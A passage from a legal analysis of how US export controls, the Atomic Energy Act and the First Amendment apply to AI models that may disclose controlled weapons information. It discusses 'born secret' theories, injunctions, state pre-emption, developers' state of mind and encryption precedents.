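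Whether someone can "retrieve" a secret depends heavily on the prompt. A model that answers a beginner's plain question with a secret detail has disclosed that detail. If a weapons expert supplies most of a design and asks the model to complete it, much of the information came from the expert. If someone asks for a number ten thousand times, the right one may turn up by chance, but it is useless to a person who cannot recognise it. Zhang and Henderson do not specify how easy retrieval would have to be.

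A rule based on what a model is able to work out would go further than Congress can have intended. A trained physicist may be able to work out how a weapon functions. She must keep any secret facts she knows to herself, but her ability is not "data", and the Act does not make her Restricted Data. In 2025 Zhang and Henderson thought the risk of reaching the Act's threshold was growing as models approached the ability of an undergraduate physicist. Leading models have since gone well beyond that. If ability were enough, they would all be born secret, and so would any physicist's laptop with the right simulation software.

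The lack of an exclusion for public information makes this worse. An open model trained on the web may have learned details that officials have never declassified but that anyone can read online. Under a strict version of the proposal, people all over the world may already have Restricted Data on their computers because they downloaded a general-purpose chatbot.

Courts might also hesitate to read a 1954 definition so broadly. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political significance. Mark and Scher think this doctrine would require new legislation before an agency could license the release of AI models or classify AI research, and they find no existing power to classify such research. The Atomic Energy Act is clearer about nuclear secrets than about AI, but treating an entire general-purpose model as one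 of those secrets would be a very large step. Section 2166 of the U.S. Code also bars the nuclear authorities from restricting information unless a statute gives them that power.

The best reply to these objections is that harm depends on what people can get out of a model in practice, however the model stores it. If anybody could download a model and reliably obtain a weapon secret by asking for it, posting the weights would have much the same effect as posting the secret. A physicist who knows the secret differs from such a model because she can refuse to help, can go to prison for telling it, and can't be copied and downloaded by strangers. Needing software to open a compressed file doesn't make its contents harmless, and the department's own regulations distinguish information from the medium that holds it.

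That reply is persuasive for a model that has memorised a secret or reliably produces it from a simple prompt, but less so for a system that must carry out a research project to reach the answer. Zhang and Henderson treat such systems as a separate problem, and recommend that the government test both open models with embedded nuclear information and AI systems that could reconstruct secrets using tools.

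A narrower rule would keep most of what is useful in their proposal. Under it, a developer would disclose Restricted Data by publishing weights if ordinary users could reliably obtain a specific secret with prompts that did not already contain it. The government could then object to a dangerous release without claiming that the weights had been secret since training, and a developer could keep a closed model without treating its whole engineering staff as holders of nuclear secrets. No statute or regulation states this test, but it fits the Act's verbs better than a doctrine that weights are born secret.

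### Stopping a release without a prosecution

The government could act long before a criminal trial. According to Zhang and Henderson, the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can subpoena a developer to evaluate its model's outputs if either suspects that the model is disclosing sensitive nuclear information. A subpoena normally compels people to testify or hand over documents, so officials could probably obtain conversation logs and the results of tests the company had already run. It is less clear that they could make the company run new tests this way.

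An injunction is the stronger tool. Under section 2280 of the U.S. Code, if the nuclear authorities judge that a person "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation of the Act, the Attorney General may ask a court to stop it. The Justice Department relied on this provision against *The Progressive*, and could use it without charging anyone with a crime.

The provision would suit the planned release of an open model well. A developer that has announced a date for posting its weights is plainly "about to" act, as the magazine was. If government testers had extracted a secret with simple prompts, the Attorney General could show a judge the transcripts in private. Officials would need to move quickly, because an injunction against the developer cannot remove the weights from computers in other countries. Paul Weiss, a law firm, warned in July 2026 that government action after a release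 will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models.

Nobody knows what users will ask a closed model next, so the government would find it easier to rely on secrets the model had already disclosed. A judge could order the company to block the subject, or to withdraw the model until the company could block it. The first order would be much easier to justify, because most people use these products for purposes unrelated to weapons.

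Section 2280 also covers violations of regulations issued under the Act, which may give the government an easier argument. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce Part 1045's rule on review before publication against a developer about to post its model's weights, and would not have to prove the intent that section 2274 requires. The developer would reply that the rule does not cover a file of weights, and that the department cannot use a regulation to claim power over private publishers that Congress never gave it. Section 2166 gives some support to the second argument. Either route would also raise the First Amendment objections to prior restraints.

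A lawsuit could itself reveal sensitive information. In 1979 the government revealed through its case that Morland's description was broadly correct. An injunction against a model would similarly reveal that the model contained something worth extracting, and if an earlier version were already public, people would know to look for it there.

Officials have sometimes influenced releases without going to court. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a White House request to Anthropic that had no legal basis and that the company could in theory have ignored. If a model disclosed nuclear secrets, the government would have a specific statute to rely on, but it would have to convince a judge.

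### Would the Act override state AI laws?

Congress can override, or "pre-empt", state law by saying so in a statute. It can instead take over an entire subject and leave the states no room to legislate, which lawyers call field pre-emption. Federal law also overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

Zhang and Henderson raise field pre-emption in relation to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest models liable for "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act already regulates the disclosure of nuclear information. Zhang and Henderson argue that because the Act has no savings clause (a provision that preserves other laws), the federal government may have exclusive authority over this subject.

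The Act's aims give them some support. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* commits the federal nuclear authorities to controlling the spread and declassification of Restricted Data. That control would be hard to maintain if each state decided for itself which facts about nuclear weapons were safe to publish.

But the Act contains savings clauses. Section 2279 of the U.S. Code says that the offences of communicating and receiving Restricted Data do not exclude "the applicable provisions of any other laws". Section 2166 has a similar clause for the Act's main provisions on controlling information. Neither clause specifies whether "other laws" include state laws. Section 2166 also forbids any "Government agency", which the Act defines as a federal body, to use those other laws inconsistently with the Act. That suggests Congress was thinking mainly of other federal statutes, such as the Espionage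 Act. Even so, these clauses make exclusive federal authority harder to establish than Zhang and Henderson suppose.

SB 1047 would also have attached liability to deaths and damage rather than to the disclosure of a secret itself. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal nuclear law did not bar a jury from awarding punitive damages under Oklahoma law for a worker's plutonium contamination, even though federal rules governed safety at the plant. The case concerned radiation, not information, but it shows that federal control of a nuclear subject does not automatically rule out state-law injury claims.

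The argument is weaker still against SB 53, which California enacted in 2025 in place of the vetoed bill. SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks on how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a nuclear weapon. It does not prohibit any answer or require state approval for a release. ARI, an advocacy group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check them. The lack of checks makes the law weaker as a safety measure but easier to reconcile with federal secrecy. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's final version excluded lawful federal activity and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

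A conflict could still arise if a model disclosed a weapon secret and the company described the incident in full to California officials, because the company might then be passing Restricted Data to people without clearances. The company could avoid this by leaving the secret out of its report, and SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to comply with federal law.

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) involves much the same issues, since The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes New York as having replicated SB 53. The version that legislators first passed, in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If that ban had survived, a developer could have argued more plausibly that New York was deciding which nuclear information a model might disclose. The argument would have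 covered only nuclear risks, because the Atomic Energy Act doesn't apply to biological or chemical weapons.

The federal government has other ways to challenge state AI laws. According to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung 2026), the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, and a court blocked enforcement within days. Congress could also expressly pre-empt state laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it on July 1 (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

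## What must a prosecutor prove about an AI developer's state of mind?

To convict an AI developer of an export crime, a prosecutor must prove that it acted wilfully, which in most courts means that it knew the export was illegal. For the main offence of disclosing nuclear secrets, it is enough to prove that the developer had "reason to believe" that someone would use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Civil export fines generally require no proof of fault. A company whose chatbot gives one controlled answer by accident is therefore much more likely to face a fine than a criminal trial, but its own test results can make a criminal case easier to bring.

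Lawyers call the knowledge or intent that a prosecutor must prove "scienter". It varies widely between these laws.

| Law | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EAR civil penalty, 50 U.S.C. 4819(c) | Generally none | $300,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater; loss of licences or export rights |
| ITAR civil penalty, 22 U.S.C. 2778(e) | Generally none | $1.2 million or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater |
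| ITAR and EAR crimes, 22 U.S.C. 2778(c) and 50 U.S.C. 4819(b) | "Willfully" | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Disclosure of Restricted Data by insiders, 42 U.S.C. 2277 | "Knowingly", plus knowledge or reason to believe that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorised | $12,500 fine |
| Communicating Restricted Data, 42 U.S.C. 2274(b) | "Reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
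| Communicating Restricted Data, 42 U.S.C. 2274(a) | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| Acquiring Restricted Data, 42 U.S.C. 2275 | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| Injunction, 42 U.S.C. 2280 | None of its own, though the threatened violation may require one | Court order |

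The export maximums apply to each violation, and the civil maximums are base figures. In 2022, Congress raised the ITAR figure from $500,000, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade law. The government generally adjusts the EAR figure for inflation every year, according to the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties*.

Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, the Commerce Department can also bar anyone convicted under the EAR, the ITAR or the Espionage Act from exporting for up to ten years. It can extend the bar to people and firms connected to the offender through ownership, control or a position of responsibility.

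### Fines without fault

Congress wrote "willfully" into the EAR's criminal penalty but left it out of the civil one. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), which concerned an earlier export statute with a similar division, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Commerce Department could impose a civil penalty without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. Contributors to Just Security apply the same principle to chatbots and conclude that a developer would not escape liability just because a user had bypassed its model's safeguards with a jailbreak.

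If an agency treated every controlled answer as a separate violation, a hundred answers could expose a company to $30 million in fines under the EAR. In practice, fault affects the size of the penalty. The statute lets the Commerce Secretary set penalty standards based on the seriousness of the violation, the violator's culpability and its cooperation in disclosing the violation. The company is also entitled to a hearing before it has to pay.

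Some EAR violations require knowledge. For example, a firm may not finance, forward or "otherwise service" an export when it knows that a violation is about to occur. A cloud company that only rents servers to a chatbot business could argue that it didn't know, although a separate ban on "permitting" a violation doesn't mention knowledge. The chatbot business would not have that defence, because it sends the replies itself.

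Liability without fault is hard on a company that cannot inspect its model's answers before sending them, but it gives the company a reason to test the model.

### What "wilfully" means in export law

The Supreme Court's leading case on the word "willfully" is *Bryan v. United States* (1998), about a man who dealt in firearms without a federal licence. Bryan knew he was breaking the law, but prosecutors had not shown that he knew about the licensing requirement. The Court upheld his conviction because knowing that the conduct was unlawful was enough.

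That is already more than most crimes require. The D.C. Circuit explained in *United States v. Pheerayuth Burden* (2019) that a person normally acts "knowingly" if they know the facts that make an act illegal, even if they have never heard of the law. The Supreme Court has required knowledge of the particular legal duty in only two contexts, criminal tax evasion and splitting up cash transactions to avoid bank reports. It considered those rules so technical that people could break them while thinking they were doing nothing wrong.

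Appeals courts have differed over how to apply this to arms exports. The defendant in the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Roth* (2011) was a University of Tennessee professor who worked on plasma devices for controlling military drones. He let Chinese and Iranian graduate students use project data or equipment, and later took project files to China after the university's export control officer had rejected his view that the research was in the public domain. Roth argued that the government had to prove he knew the Munitions List covered the material. The court held that the government had to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful.

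The Fourth Circuit reached the same conclusion in *United States v. Brian Bishop* (2014). Bishop, a foreign service officer, tried to ship nearly 10,000 rounds of ammunition to Jordan with his household goods, and the inventory he signed listed them as weights. Only some of the rounds were on the Munitions List, and he argued he could not have known his conduct was illegal without knowing which ones. The court upheld his conviction because he had believed shipping any of them was illegal. In *United States v. Mark Henry* (2018), the Second Circuit applied the same test to a man who exported rocket and missile materials to Taiwan under several false names.

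The Seventh Circuit applied a more demanding standard in *United States v. Doli Syarief Pulungan* (2009). Pulungan tried to send 100 riflescopes to Indonesia through Saudi Arabia because he thought the United States had an arms embargo on Indonesia, but the government had lifted it two years earlier. DDTC had privately told the manufacturer that the scopes were defense articles, but the public did not learn this until the trial. The court reversed Pulungan's conviction because his plan to evade an embargo that no longer existed did not prove that he knew the scopes needed a licence. The government had conceded that the statute requires such specific knowledge, so the court did not have to decide that question.

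The Seventh Circuit adopted the requirement itself six years later, in *United States v. Ronald A. Dobek* (2015). Dobek had sold cockpit seals for F-16 fighters to the Venezuelan air force. The court said the jury should have been required to find that he knew it was illegal to export those parts, not only that it was illegal to export whatever was on the list. It upheld the conviction anyway because the evidence was overwhelming. Dobek had certified to his supplier that he understood the ITAR covered the seals, then posted them in a box labelled "base molding".

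Roth asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement, according to Export Law Blog, but the justices did not take the case. Suppose an engineer emails a controlled sensor method to Brazil. The export is illegal, as the engineer believes, but the engineer wrongly thinks the reason is a US embargo on Brazil. The Seventh Circuit would probably acquit, while a court following Roth or Bishop might convict.

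The difference is smaller in ordinary cases. The D.C. Circuit reads most of the decisions as requiring proof that defendants knew it was illegal to export the items without a licence. Burden had sent rifle magazines and a grenade-launcher mount to Thailand, and said he had hidden gun parts in other shipments to get them past Thai customs. The judges warned that a jury could not convict him of breaking American export law on the ground that he thought he was breaking Thai import law. They had already overturned the convictions because of an unrelated error, and gave this warning as guidance for a retrial.

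An AI developer could argue for the stricter standard because the courts' reasons for the looser one fit chatbots poorly. The Sixth Circuit thought that only "educated parties with atypical access" to military systems could export defense articles, but a chatbot company may never have seen a military system. The Fourth Circuit thought that sending AK-47 ammunition to Jordan would strike an ordinary person as potentially unlawful. Answering an engineering question would not strike an ordinary person that way. The courts could reply that a developer who knows an answer is illegal isn't an innocent party who needs protection.

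The lack of official guidance on model outputs is probably more useful to the defence. A company may honestly believe that its answers contain only public information, or that the user is the exporter. The judge at Roth's trial told the jurors that someone who believed in good faith that the conduct was lawful had not acted wilfully. These cases all concern arms exports, but the EAR's criminal provision also uses the word "wilfully", and courts would probably read it similarly.

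### Knowing the risk and knowing about a particular answer

Every large developer knows that its model might produce something controlled, but that knowledge is far from enough to prove wilfulness. In Dobek's case, the Seventh Circuit pointed out that a person may know that the Munitions List exists, and that nothing on it can lawfully leave the country, without knowing that a particular item is on it. A developer often knows even less, because the controlled information may not exist until the model writes it.

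A prosecutor could reply that the company can forecast unlicensed exports from its test results. Suppose tests show that one in every 10,000 technical questions from abroad gets a controlled answer, and the company receives a million such questions a month. It can expect about 100 unlicensed exports a month, though it cannot predict which ones. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something will happen, so this forecast might satisfy an EAR rule that depends on knowledge.

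Knowing the model's failure rate would be much weaker evidence of a crime. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the guilty mind must relate to the export in the indictment, and the company knew only that this particular answer had a one in 10,000 chance of disclosing controlled information. Similarly, a car maker that expects a few faulty brakes in every million does not wilfully injure the drivers who get them.

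The position changes if the failures are concentrated in one subject. If the model reveals the military infrared sensor's unpublished production method in reply to nearly every question about the sensor, the company knows what the next person to ask will receive, even if no employee reads the reply. One of Roth's convictions concerned a file on his laptop that he never opened in China. The Sixth Circuit held that a jury could infer he knew the file contained controlled information, because it involved essentially the same technology as the project he had been working on, and officials had warned him about that project.

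### What counts as a company's knowledge

Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees know and do within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. In an AI company, knowledge of the relevant facts may be spread among several people. A tester may know that the model gives out the sensor method, a product manager may know that the service is about to open in Brazil, and a lawyer may know that sending the method there would need a licence.

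In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash transactions, the First Circuit allowed a jury to add employees' knowledge together. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, the D.C. Circuit rejected that approach to proving scienter. The D.C. Circuit's position makes more sense for wilfulness. Adding up facts may show that a company had all the information it needed, but in the AI example nobody has decided to break the law.

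The difficulty disappears once the tester's report reaches someone who understands it and can stop the launch. The First Circuit's *United States v. Zhen Zhou Wu* (2013) describes this happening at Chitron, a company that bought electronic parts in the United States and sold them in China. By 2005 suppliers were telling an employee "every day" that the parts needed export licences, and she passed the warnings to Wu, the owner, through his office manager. In 2007 a new manager left a day-long meeting on export compliance alarmed and drafted a plan to bring the firm within the law. Wu told him he was overreacting and should concentrate on keeping the office profitable. The court upheld most of the convictions but vacated two because the trial judge had wrongly taken a question away from the jury.

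An AI executive who told safety staff to stop raising a documented leak before a launch would be in a similar position. Wu had also told staff to say they did not know where the parts were going. Concealment like this is common in these cases. According to Export Law Blog, criminal export prosecutions almost always rely on mislabelled goods as the main sign of intent. Against an AI company, a prosecutor could use a deleted test result instead. Wilfully making a false statement or omitting a material fact in an ITAR licence application is itself a crime.

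A company can't avoid liability by refusing to look, either. The Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a deep fryer. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness isn't enough, and neither is recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk. The company in that case had asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied a competitor's fryer. An AI firm would be doing much the same if it commissioned an export review and withheld the tests that showed the sensor leak.

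The Second Circuit, which calls this doctrine "conscious avoidance", approved the jury instruction on it given at Henry's trial. Henry's supplier had prominently displayed licence warnings in its messages to him, but he testified that he had never seen them.

Wilful blindness is hard to reconcile with a wilfulness requirement, because avoiding a fact is different from knowing that an act is illegal. In *United States v. Jeffrey Reichert* (2014), a Sixth Circuit copyright case, the defendant argued that an instruction on deliberate ignorance had in effect removed the need to prove wilfulness. The court affirmed his conviction, with one judge dissenting. A court trying an AI company could reduce the problem by letting the prosecutor use wilful blindness only to prove that the company knew what its model would write. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the company knew it was illegal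 to send that answer abroad.

A warning from officials can show that a developer knew the law. If Anthropic had gone on serving foreign users after the June 2026 is-informed letter, it could hardly have claimed not to know that Commerce required a licence. It could have argued that the letter was unlawful, and if a court had agreed, there would have been no valid requirement to break. If the court had disagreed, Anthropic's sincere belief in that argument would probably not have been a defence. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a person who misunderstands the tax law may not be acting wilfully, but that a person who understands the law and considers it unconstitutional has no such defence.

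A letter also proves knowledge only of what it covers. A letter about a whole model would prove the company knew that exporting the model needed a licence, but not that the company knew the model could produce the sensor method.

### "Reason to believe" under the Atomic Energy Act

The nuclear offences do not use the word "willfully". Under section 2274(b) of the U.S. Code, a person who communicates Restricted Data must have reason to believe that someone will use "such data" to harm the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Section 2277, which covers contractors and other insiders, requires knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is restricted, but section 2274(b) does not. Read literally, it could apply to a developer that never suspected an answer was secret, though anyone with good reason to expect a foreign weapons programme to use an answer would usually suspect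 that it was sensitive.

The Supreme Court considered very similar wording from the Espionage Act in *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Gorin, a Soviet agent, had paid an employee of naval intelligence for reports on Japanese activities in the United States. He argued that the Act was too vague to enforce. The Court disagreed, partly because the government had to prove bad faith by showing that the defendant intended, or had reason to believe, that the information would be used to injure the United States or to benefit a foreign nation. It also held that a benefit to any foreign nation was enough, even if the United States suffered no injury.

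Judge Warren read the state-of-mind requirement more loosely in *United States v. Progressive*, relying on officials' warnings without examining what the magazine's editors thought. Under the *Gorin* standard, those warnings would still count as evidence, but so would the editor's sworn statement that publication would benefit the country. Warren was also deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction, whereas a criminal jury would have to find the required state of mind beyond reasonable doubt.

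Zhang and Henderson think Warren's approach could be dangerous for AI developers, because developers often warn the public about their own products. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that the industry was "substantially closer" to models that posed real cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If a model later disclosed a nuclear secret, a prosecutor could offer such a statement as proof that the company had reason to believe the information would be harmful.

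A jury might well hear evidence that a developer had warned about the risks of future models, but it would prove little on its own. Section 2274(b) refers to "such data", meaning the data the defendant communicated, and to what will happen to it. A forecast that some future model might help with some weapon doesn't identify any data or any likely user. Developers also tend to publish these warnings alongside accounts of their tests and filters, which are evidence of good faith. If prosecutors could use general warnings as proof of guilt, companies would have a strong reason to stop publishing them.

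An internal report that a model reliably gives a particular secret to anyone who asks would be much stronger evidence. Even then, the prosecutor would have to connect the disclosure to a foreign nation or to an injury to the United States. A foreign user does not count as a foreign nation, and may be a student with no connection to any government. The prosecutor's case would be stronger if the secret were available to the whole world, because it would be hard to deny that foreign weapons programmes would find it.

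An injunction under section 2280 is not a punishment, but if the government relies on section 2274(b), it must still show that the developer probably has reason to believe that harm will follow. Officials can help create that state of mind by showing the developer their evidence before it acts. They did something similar when they visited the editors of *The Progressive*.

### Four developers

Suppose a small company launches a chatbot without checking whether it gives out controlled information, and a user in Brazil obtains the sensor method. The company could face a civil fine, which an agency might reasonably increase because the company made no checks. A criminal case would probably fail if nobody at the company knew about the method or thought it likely to appear. The result could be different if an engineer had proposed testing for it and a manager had refused to avoid learning the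 answer. If the manager also believed a leak was highly probable, the refusal would probably meet both conditions for wilful blindness.

A company that tests thoroughly and blocks what it finds is unlikely to be prosecuted when somebody invents a new jailbreak. It can still face civil liability, but its test records help its case by showing that it tried to comply. Reporting the leak could also help. *Violations of the ITAR, EAR or OFAC Regulations* (2014), an article by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes self-disclosure as one of the best ways to show that a violation was not wilful. At the time, the Justice Department's policy was not to prosecute companies that voluntarily made complete disclosures. The policy did not protect individuals, so a report that helped the company could still lead to the prosecution of an executive who had ignored the problem.

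A developer is most exposed to an export prosecution when it knows about a specific gap in its safeguards and leaves it open. Suppose a company's filter catches questions about the sensor in English but not in Portuguese. The testers report this, the company's lawyer advises that the method needs an export licence, and the chief executive launches the product in Brazil anyway because the repair would take a month. The executive knows what the model will disclose, who is likely to receive it and that sending it is illegal. That knowledge should satisfy even the Seventh Circuit's standard.

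Small changes to those facts could change the result. If the company had found the gap after launch and closed it within days, its conduct would look like an attempt to comply. If the lawyer had honestly but wrongly advised that the method was already in the public domain, the executive might have believed the launch was lawful. A prosecutor would then look at what the lawyer had been told.

The last developer publishes a model's weights after a test shows that the model discloses a secret. Under the EAR, the developer's state of mind may not matter, because published weights are probably outside the regulations and nobody exports an answer when a foreign user runs the model at home. The ITAR are less protective of online publication, but a prosecutor would still have to show that releasing a general-purpose model exported technical data. It would also be hard to prove that the developer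 wilfully broke the rules if it had taken careful legal advice on such an uncertain question.

The Atomic Energy Act is a greater threat to this developer if the secret concerns nuclear weapons. A company's own testers may be unable to tell whether the model's answer is right, so a "positive" result proves only that the model wrote something plausible. But if government experts had tested the model and told the company that ordinary users could extract a specific secret, the company would have reason to believe that foreign governments would use it. Wanting to support open research would be a good answer to a charge under section 2274(a), which requires intent to do harm or to help a foreign nation, but a much weaker one under section 2274(b). Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under either provision.

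### Does liability discourage testing?

A developer that never tested its model is safer from prosecution than one that tested, found a gap in its safeguards and didn't fix it, even if both sent the same answer to the same user. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer not to test for controlled information, or not to record what it finds. Testing can also create an export if a foreign employee reads the result.

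However, avoiding tests does not protect a company from civil fines, and it can make the company look more culpable when an agency sets the amount. It also means the company will learn about leaks from its users or the government, by which time it may have made many more unlicensed exports.

Ignorance can also become culpable as evidence about models accumulates. A developer that knows the Law Reform Institute obtained what was likely technical data from similar models, but still forbids its staff to test its own, is closer to wilful blindness than one with no reason to suspect a problem. The Institute's tests would not be enough on their own, because they don't prove that any other model is likely to disclose a particular method, but they would make a deliberate decision not to test harder to explain.

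This reply removes only part of the incentive. A company that is careless, or that never thinks about export law, is not wilfully blind under the test in *Global-Tech*. Criminal law will therefore sometimes treat it more leniently than a competitor that investigated and then delayed a repair. That difference is defensible as a judgement about blame, because the competitor chose to let a known leak continue, but it is less satisfactory as a way of preventing leaks.

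Agencies could reduce the problem by promising lower penalties, or none, to developers that test in good faith, report serious findings and fix them promptly. The Just Security contributors argue that regulators probably cannot expect a model never to disclose controlled information, and should set stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies than for ordinary dual-use items. The promise would have to cover the period between finding a gap and closing it, because that is when a test result is most dangerous to the company that commissioned it.

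## Does the First Amendment permit these controls?

The First Amendment probably lets the government require a licence before someone helps a particular foreign recipient with weapons technology. It probably does not let the government require one for publishing unclassified technical information to the world, unless publication would almost certainly cause grave and immediate harm. A chatbot's reply falls between these cases. Posting a model's weights looks more like publication, but lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech at all. The licensing procedures could also be challenged, because they give officials wide discretion and applicants little chance to contest a decision in court.

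Requiring an export licence to send information abroad can amount to requiring permission to speak. The licensing rule is then a prior restraint, like the injunction in *Progressive*. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, so the government has to justify them.

### The Justice Department's own doubts

Some of the clearest criticism came from inside the government. In 1978 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, reviewed the ITAR after President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked how the regulations affected public work in cryptography, the science of secret codes. As then drafted, the rules could require a licence for almost any talk or conversation, at home or abroad, in which technical data might reach a foreigner. The office concluded that such a system was presumptively unconstitutional.

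The State Department proposed narrower rules in December 1980 and asked for another opinion. The head of the office, Olson (1981), replied the following July in *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*. He accepted licensing when an exporter has agreed to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use technology. He reasoned that the speech is then part of conduct that the government may control, much as telling an accomplice how to get into a bank is part of a robbery. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, since a foreign company that makes arms in its own country breaks no American law, but he thought the government could still stop Americans from taking part.

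Olson also expected courts to let the government require licenses for technical data in weapons sales material, because advertising gets less constitutional protection. But he argued that charging for information does not make it advertising, since authors charge for books. On that reasoning, a subscription fee does not reduce whatever protection a chatbot's answers have.

He objected to requiring licenses for people who have no connection to any foreign enterprise and merely have reason to know that somebody might take the data abroad and use it to make arms. His examples were a university lecturer and an engineer discussing theory at home with foreign friends. He considered licensing their speech generally unconstitutional without special circumstances, such as someone giving an adversary military information for immediate use against the United States. He thought the government had more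 room to control data with only military uses, but even then he doubted that it could always require a license for a lecture attended by citizens of allied countries.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* raised similar doubts about the Commerce Department's rules. The office thought a licensing system for technical data was likely to survive only if it was limited to exports that would probably cause grave harm under the Pentagon Papers test. A law that punished people after an export, rather than requiring a license beforehand, could cover far more.

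These opinions do not bind courts, and both agencies have since rewritten their regulations. The ITAR now exclude more university research and conference papers than the 1980 proposal did, but they cover more disclosures to foreigners inside the United States. The proposal generally treated such a disclosure as an export only if the speaker had reason to know that the data would leave the country, a condition that today's deemed-export rule lacks. In 2015 the State Department proposed requiring approval before publication, which would have applied licensing directly to the people Olson wanted to exempt, but it abandoned the proposal.

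### Convictions for helping foreign customers

Olson relied heavily on *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Edler, an American aerospace firm, had agreed to give a French company technical help with a tape-wrapping programme. The State Department refused to license the exports, but Edler carried out the contract anyway. Edler was convicted and argued on appeal that the government could not require a licence for speech.

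The court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had read the rules too broadly. It limited the rules to data "significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List". If the information had both peaceful and military uses, the exporter also had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. The judges thought that, with those limits, the rules controlled the conduct of helping foreigners obtain military equipment and did not interfere with protected speech.

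Those limits could help an AI company, because much engineering information has both civilian and military uses and the company usually knows nothing about a user's plans. A company that received a civil fine for one automated answer, without proof of fault, could argue that *Edler* makes knowledge of the user's purpose a constitutional requirement. The argument is serious but far from certain to succeed, because *Edler* was a criminal case and Olson doubted that it had stated the constitutional rule exactly. He also thought the government could argue that the danger is a foreign firm's new ability to make weapons, whatever the firm currently plans.

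The Ninth Circuit later upheld two convictions against First Amendment challenges. The defendant in *United States v. Posey* (1989) had conspired to send military technical data to South Africa. The court held that the government could restrict exports of military information even if Americans could get the same information at home. In *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), an engineer at a Navy contractor had tried to send technical data about naval systems to China. The court considered the export law content-neutral, meaning that it was aimed at the spread of military technology and not at particular ideas. The court therefore applied a more lenient test than the one for laws that target speech for its content.

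Both men had a particular foreign destination in mind, so their cases are easy to reconcile with *Edler*. The cases offer little guidance on a company that automatically answers questions from strangers.

### Encryption code

The closest precedents for AI come from lawsuits over encryption software in the 1990s. Like an AI model, this software contains information and also makes a machine do something. The government restricted exports of strong encryption because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

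Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export a book on cryptography and a disk containing source code printed in the book. The State Department required a licence for the disk but not for the book. In 1996 a federal trial judge in Washington rejected Karn's First Amendment claim, reasoning that the government was not trying to suppress the ideas on the disk. The appeals court sent the case back the next year without deciding the question, because responsibility for most encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department.

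Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. In October 1993 the State Department told him that everything he had submitted, including the paper, was a defense article. It did not say that the rules didn't cover the paper until June 1995, after he had sued. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), officials added that he could publish or teach his explanatory notes freely but would need a licence to export them in order to help a foreign person operate encryption software. Olson had drawn roughly the same line. The judge held that licensing the software was an unlawful prior restraint, though she did not find the definition of "export" vague or overbroad.

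Bernstein won again after the Commerce Department took over, and a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld the judgment in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It rejected the government's argument that code is different because it can control a computer. The judges pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said this should not give officials unlimited power to restrain speech. They also held that cutting Bernstein off from foreign listeners restricted his own right to speak, so the government could not defend the rule by saying it covered only exports.

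The majority deliberately kept its ruling narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on compiled object code. Judge Nelson dissented, reasoning that most people want encryption code to use it, not to read it. He thought Bernstein might have a valid claim about his own work but should not have been allowed to challenge the regulations as a whole.

*Bernstein* has little formal authority today. Later in 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The Commerce Department relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never decided whether the old rules were constitutional.

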